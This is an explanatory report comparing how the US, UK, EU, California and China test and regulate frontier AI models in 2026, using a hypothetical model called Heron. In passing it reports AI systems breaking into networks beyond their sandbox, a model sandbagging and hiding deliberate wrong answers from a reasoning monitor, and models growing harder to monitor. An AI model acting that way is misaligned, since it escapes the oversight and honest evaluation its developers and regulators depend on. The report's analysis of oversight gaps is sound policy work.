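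The centre's position has since weakened. In November, the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could help urgent findings reach people with the authority to act, but it could also let political considerations affect which findings come out. Outsiders can't check for this while the centre publishes nothing.

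The White House has meanwhile asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
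- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, as three of the signatories' models had done that summer. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This weakens the requirement for an outside auditor, though it still goes further than the Seoul commitments, under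 which a company could involve no outsiders.

### The case for voluntary tests

Voluntary tests have the advantage of speed. The agencies wrote their framework in two months, whereas a law could take years and might be out of date when it passed. Companies could also cooperate before the framework was finished. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

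Cooperation can also make a test better, as it did when OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. A law can require access, but a company that resents the test might hand over only what the law names, as late as the law allows. The administration also has broader reasons for preferring to work with companies, and the order's opening section describes "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation.

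Secrecy has a good justification too, at least for the test items, because developers could train on them if they were published. Publishing the NSA's tests might also reveal unfixed software flaws or methods the agency uses itself.

This argument doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. MLCommons hides its official AILuminate prompts but publishes the hazards it tests for, the grading scale and the rules for companies. The White House could keep its hacking problems classified and still publish who may submit a model, who reviews it and what happens afterwards.

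Critics of the secrecy disagree about what it conceals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, feared that the rules were too strict rather than too weak, and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both could be right about different companies. A large developer that helped shape the framework may find it easy to satisfy, while a smaller one may feel it can't safely refuse a review whose terms it has never read.

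### One agency and a secret threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper argues that nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice a flaw in the benchmark.

Such flaws occur even in careful tests, such as the protein test that OpenAI retired. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold for years.

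The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for government agencies. Many already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

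This would avoid the funding problem with Accenture's work at Anthropic, because the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, and the ones the federation names already work for the agencies whose benchmarks they would check. They would be well placed to find a technical error but might hesitate to publicise it. The federation acknowledges that another reviewer would add time and cost, and the extra time could be a problem within a 30-day limit.

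It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This is the easier half of the proposal and would cost little. Early access to a model that can find unknown flaws is a large advantage, but a water company or a small security firm currently has no public rule for checking whether it qualifies.

Neither change would widen the tests beyond hacking. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, though CAISSI might still test it under a separate agreement. A hacking benchmark also does not measure the kind of misbehaviour that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The order's 30 days depend on a planned release, so they would never begin for a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

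Congresswoman Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She argued that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency could explain its decisions more openly, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced attacks.

### The letter that took two models off the market

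Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model by other means. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing the export controls that led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models.

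This did not contradict the order, because the refusal to create licensing applies only to Section 3 and does not affect other powers. But it changes what "voluntary" means, because a company that declines a test in August knows that the government effectively withdrew two models in June, and that the letter came without a published standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not publicly disclosed the letter.

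Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule. They restrict who receives a technology, so the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. A company able to check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans, including criminals, without changing its safeguards. A formal process might also have shown before the suspension, rather than during it, that weaker models could do the same tasks.

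### Britain's institute and the proposed compact

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. It is part of a government department and tests models by agreement, which is why Anthropic could decline to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

The institute is much more open about what it finds. Its report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, named the models and disclosed the setup error that had helped them. Readers could judge that result, which they can't do with a classified benchmark or a centre that has stopped publishing. But a report published after a release has limited influence on it, and this one appeared in December, three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

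*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office on November 30, calls for countries to agree on common principles, including that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

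The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Much will depend on the wording, as the Seoul commitments show. "Independent checks" could mean a government test that every developer must pass, or an auditor that each company picks, as in the White House accord.

The compact may also delay British legislation. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Britain passes such a law, developers can keep refusing the institute access.

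### Anthropic's leaked bill

A draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let the US government block a model, but only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

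The court requirement is attractive after June because a judge would have asked the Commerce Department for its evidence and heard Anthropic's reply. Anthropic, which received the letter, has a clear interest in such a rule, but any developer would benefit from knowing what the government has to prove.

A pre-release test can rarely show that a catastrophe is "imminent", because nobody outside the company has used the model yet. The test can show that a model can break into a hardened network, but a court would also want to know whether somebody was about to use it that way and whether the safeguards would stop them. To block the release of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the government would have had to prove that OpenAI was wrong about its safeguards and that a catastrophe was close.

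The standard works worst for open-weight models, because a risk that looks distant at release may not become imminent until a court order can no longer recall the weights.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

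## Testing required by law: the European Union, California and China

The European Union, China and several American states have laws that require some developers to test their models or report on their tests, but Congress has not made safety testing compulsory. The laws differ most in who decides whether a result is good enough.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to launch a chatbot in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai on March 1, 2027. The model behind it, Heron, took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and is much better at hacking than the company's earlier models. Few real developers face all three laws. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their models in mainland China.

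| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Models that pose "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion |
| Required tests | Evaluation and adversarial testing for large-scale risks | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Set numbers of questions, mostly about prohibited content |
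| Who tests | The company, plus outside evaluators in most cases if it follows the Code of Practice | The company, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The company or an assessor it hires, and sometimes officials |
| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, in summary | The regulator |
| Who can delay or punish | The European Commission can fine the company or restrict the model | The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty | The regulator can refuse the filing or suspend the service |

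### What the AI Act makes compulsory

The AI Act sets its strictest testing requirements for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron's training took thirty times that many, so its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

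Under *Article 55* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, which in practice means red-teaming. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how long to test or what success rate would be too high.

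The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Signing it is voluntary, but developers must still meet the duties in the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

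### Heron under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By February 15, two weeks before release, Heron's developer needs a safety framework that covers these risks. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

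For each of the four risks, the framework must define measurable levels, including at least one that Heron has not reached. The company chooses these levels and may release Heron only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for abilities that testers missed and safeguards that might fail. A company that tolerates more risk could therefore release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

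The Code gives the developer less freedom over how it tests. Evaluations must be state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code lists both benchmarks and red-teaming as suitable methods, but benchmarks alone would be a poor choice for loss of control, since Prandi and colleagues found almost no questions about it in public benchmarks. If the case for releasing Heron depends on a classifier that blocks hacking requests, the developer must also test how well the classifier withstands attacks such as jailbreaks.

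When eliciting Heron's capabilities, testers must at least match the skill of the attackers the company is worried about, give the model the kind of tools its customers will use, and minimise the risk that the model hides what it can do. These requirements go further than several of the company frameworks that METR compared. Even the best available methods may fall short, as OpenAI found when it tested whether it could catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming.

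Outside evaluators must also test Heron unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for models no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, but Heron doesn't qualify because of its hacking scores. The second is for developers that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the model's risk.

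The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, so Heron's testers would need the model by February 1. SecureBio had about 16 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has signed the Code, but these shorter periods do not necessarily breach it, because the 20 days are only an example and existing tests take less time to run.

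The rules on access are also vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The company could give two evaluators very different versions of Heron and claim to have followed the Code both times.

By March 1, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, how it tested the model and what it found. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would help officials notice errors like the one Wan and colleagues found, where automatic judges counted refusals as successful attacks. Five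 samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before Heron goes on sale. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. In this case the deadline would be March 22, when people could already have been using Heron for three weeks.

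After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If they follow the rules, it may not take legal action against them or cut off their access, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that their proposal would not have let researchers test a model without its protections. The company still sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

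### Enforcement since August 2026

The testing duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

If the AI Office doubted Heron's report, it could first demand more information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict sales or order a recall. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Heron's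 developer, that would be about $60 million.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

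Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

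In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies can't ignore these questions as they could ignore a researcher's. But in the same month, an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

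The letter's main complaint was that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. To check those declarations, the EU needs people who can repeat a test or recognise a bad one. The unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR, which is about the same size, spent eleven weeks on one question about one company.

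### California's published promises

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53, a narrower and less strict law, in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

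All the main duties in California's SB 53 apply to Heron's developer, because training Heron took more operations than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ and the developer earns more than $500 million a year. The company has to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers and manages the risks of using its models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text.

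By the time Heron goes on sale, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

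SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework but sets no pass mark. If the framework rules out releasing a model that scores above 50% on a certain hacking test, and Heron scores 60%, releasing Heron would break the law. If the framework instead requires senior leaders to weigh all the evidence, the same release would probably be legal. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by making precise promises than vague ones, although outsiders can check only the precise ones.

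The company can also change its promise, for example by raising the limit from 50% to 70% on the morning of the launch. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. If xAI put its lax rule on dishonesty into its framework under SB 53, the law would require it to meet that rule and nothing stricter.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.05% of the annual revenue of Heron's developer. The law does not authorise anyone to block the release. Some of its other protections may be more useful than the fine. It bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and from punishing employees who assess such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

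Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but for financial damage this means more than $1 billion from a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

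The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Under the EU's Code, a serious breach or the theft of a model's weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

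The case for such a light law is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and government bodies check those disclosures.

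This makes sense as a first step, but SB 53 relies far more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It gives no state agency the power to run its own tests on Heron. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also think much depends on how the state applies the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. People who worked on the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, which will make some of these decisions.

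New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### How OpenAI wrote one document for two laws

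OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is its published framework in California and the public summary of its framework in the EU. OpenAI said the document applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations.

The top two levels for hacking, Tier 2 and Tier 3, closely follow "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A single report on each model serves as both the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there.

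Other parts of the legal document go beyond OpenAI's earlier policy, the Preparedness Framework. The document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which closely matches the definition in SB 53. It also adds harmful manipulation and treats loss of control as a separate category, as the EU's Code does.

The new categories are less developed than the old ones. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it, although the Code requires measurable levels for all four named risks. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may contain these tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing before it, which is plausible because a propaganda campaign may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless.

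OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control. The second includes the ability to reliably evade several kinds of evaluation and the monitoring of a model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra may have come close, because when OpenAI told it to hide its deliberate wrong answers, a monitor that read only its reasoning missed most of them. However, OpenAI says most of these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

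OpenAI's document makes a weaker commitment to outside testing than the Code does. Under the Code, signatories "will ensure" that independent evaluators test their models unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The company could still follow the stricter rule in practice, as it did when it gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Having two documents also affects what California can enforce. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the new document as that framework. If the company broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that it had misled the public, which is harder to prove than a plain breach. Companies have a good reason to keep the two documents separate, because they may promise more in a policy they can revise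 without legal risk, but the promises that go beyond the law are then the hardest to enforce.

### China's pass marks

China regulates the service people use rather than the model behind it. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China, but exempt research and internal use. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators take this category to include most general chatbots.

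Heron's developer would apply through the regulator's provincial office, submitting the assessment along with material such as its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Officials may also test the chatbot with their own questions. The national regulator then makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. An app that uses a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler local registration.

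China's filing procedure works much like a licence. Of the three governments, only China's normally makes a decision on a chatbot before the public can use it.

The tests have numerical pass marks, which come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. It became the basis for a national standard in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. A company needs three sets of test questions.

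| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third set is a good idea that many Western benchmarks lack. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on AIR-Bench but would fail in China, because it would refuse harmless questions about subjects such as history, culture and health.

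The pass marks suit offensive remarks better than answers that could contribute to a catastrophe, because an average over all the risks can't show whether a model is safe on the worst one. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 general questions concern terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. Heron could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still pass, as long as it failed no more than 75 of the other questions.

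The pass marks also cover only what a chatbot says. They include no test of whether Heron can break into a network, help a beginner in a laboratory or escape from a sandbox. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore meet every pass mark whether or not it matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. Because the rules apply to services, a company that published only a model's weights might not have to file anything.

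Chinese authorities know about the severe risks. In the 2024 document, they told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but they set no test for any of these. The September 2025 version of the official AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is guidance rather than law. Tests by the government institute CAICT go further than the filing rules.

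The filing process also helps explain why Chinese companies publish so few safety results, since a company can meet all the regulator's requirements without publishing any.

### Whether the laws have changed practice

SB 53's clearest improvement on the White House promises and the Seoul commitments is that it sets a deadline for publishing safety information. Google would probably break the law now if it published a model card as late as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and so would xAI if it released a model like Grok 4 without a safety report. If OpenAI did release GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card in March 2026, California's Attorney General would have had reason to ask for an explanation.

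It's hard to tell how much the law has changed what leading American developers publish at launch. Most of them already issued system cards before 2026, and they were also under pressure from customers, journalists and one another. OpenAI's lower threshold for severe harm is better evidence of the law's influence, because the new figures closely match California's. But this is only a change in written policy, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has rejected or altered any model because of it.

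The Code may also influence companies that haven't signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) measured eight companies against the Code's rules on outside evaluators. Four of them, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have not signed it. The comparison gives critics a more precise standard than the companies' own promises, though it puts no legal pressure on those four.

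Testing laws did not cause the large delays of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back under their own standards, and the US government relied on export controls in June. The EU gained the power to order a model's withdrawal only in August, and by late November its publicly reported steps were still limited to dialogues and requests for information.

Companies worry about the cost of such laws. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a provision in a draft of the Code calling for developers to give outsiders enough time, computing power and engineering support. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, and that bug bounties and outside research after release should count too. Such research is valuable, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. The final Code kept the demand for time and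 resources but allowed smaller companies to ask the AI Office for help.

California limits the cost by exempting smaller companies from most duties. If Heron's developer earned $400 million a year, its transparency report would need only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer would not have to publish a risk assessment, even though the model's hacking ability would be the same.

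METR (2025) has also made compliance easier by publishing a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, which anyone may copy. A small company could use it to avoid months of legal drafting. Another could copy the text, change the name and leave its practices as they were, which is the box-ticking that critics of these laws fear. An official who reads only the frameworks would have trouble telling the two companies apart.

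A limit based on training operations is easy to apply before anyone has tested a model, but it becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more ability from less computing power. A later model could match Heron with a third of its training operations and escape California's law, which covers only models above 10²⁶. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The EU's Code avoids some of this problem by requiring tests that are "state of the art". That standard rises as methods improve, but it leaves more room for argument about what it requires.

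China's pass marks leave much less room for argument, but a company can train its chatbot on similar questions until it passes. Such training matters less for the content that China's tests mainly cover, because a chatbot that has learned to avoid insults in a test will often avoid them elsewhere. It would matter much more for hacking or deception, where a model may recognise the test. A government that wanted pass marks for those risks would have to keep changing the tests and have enough experts to do so.

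California's lawmakers have begun to respond to some of these weaknesses. They want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Auditors with a legal right to be there would not need an invitation from the company, whereas METR needs one from Anthropic. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills from December 7. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would go much further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but acknowledges that SB 27 could seriously slow AI development, which is the bill's purpose.
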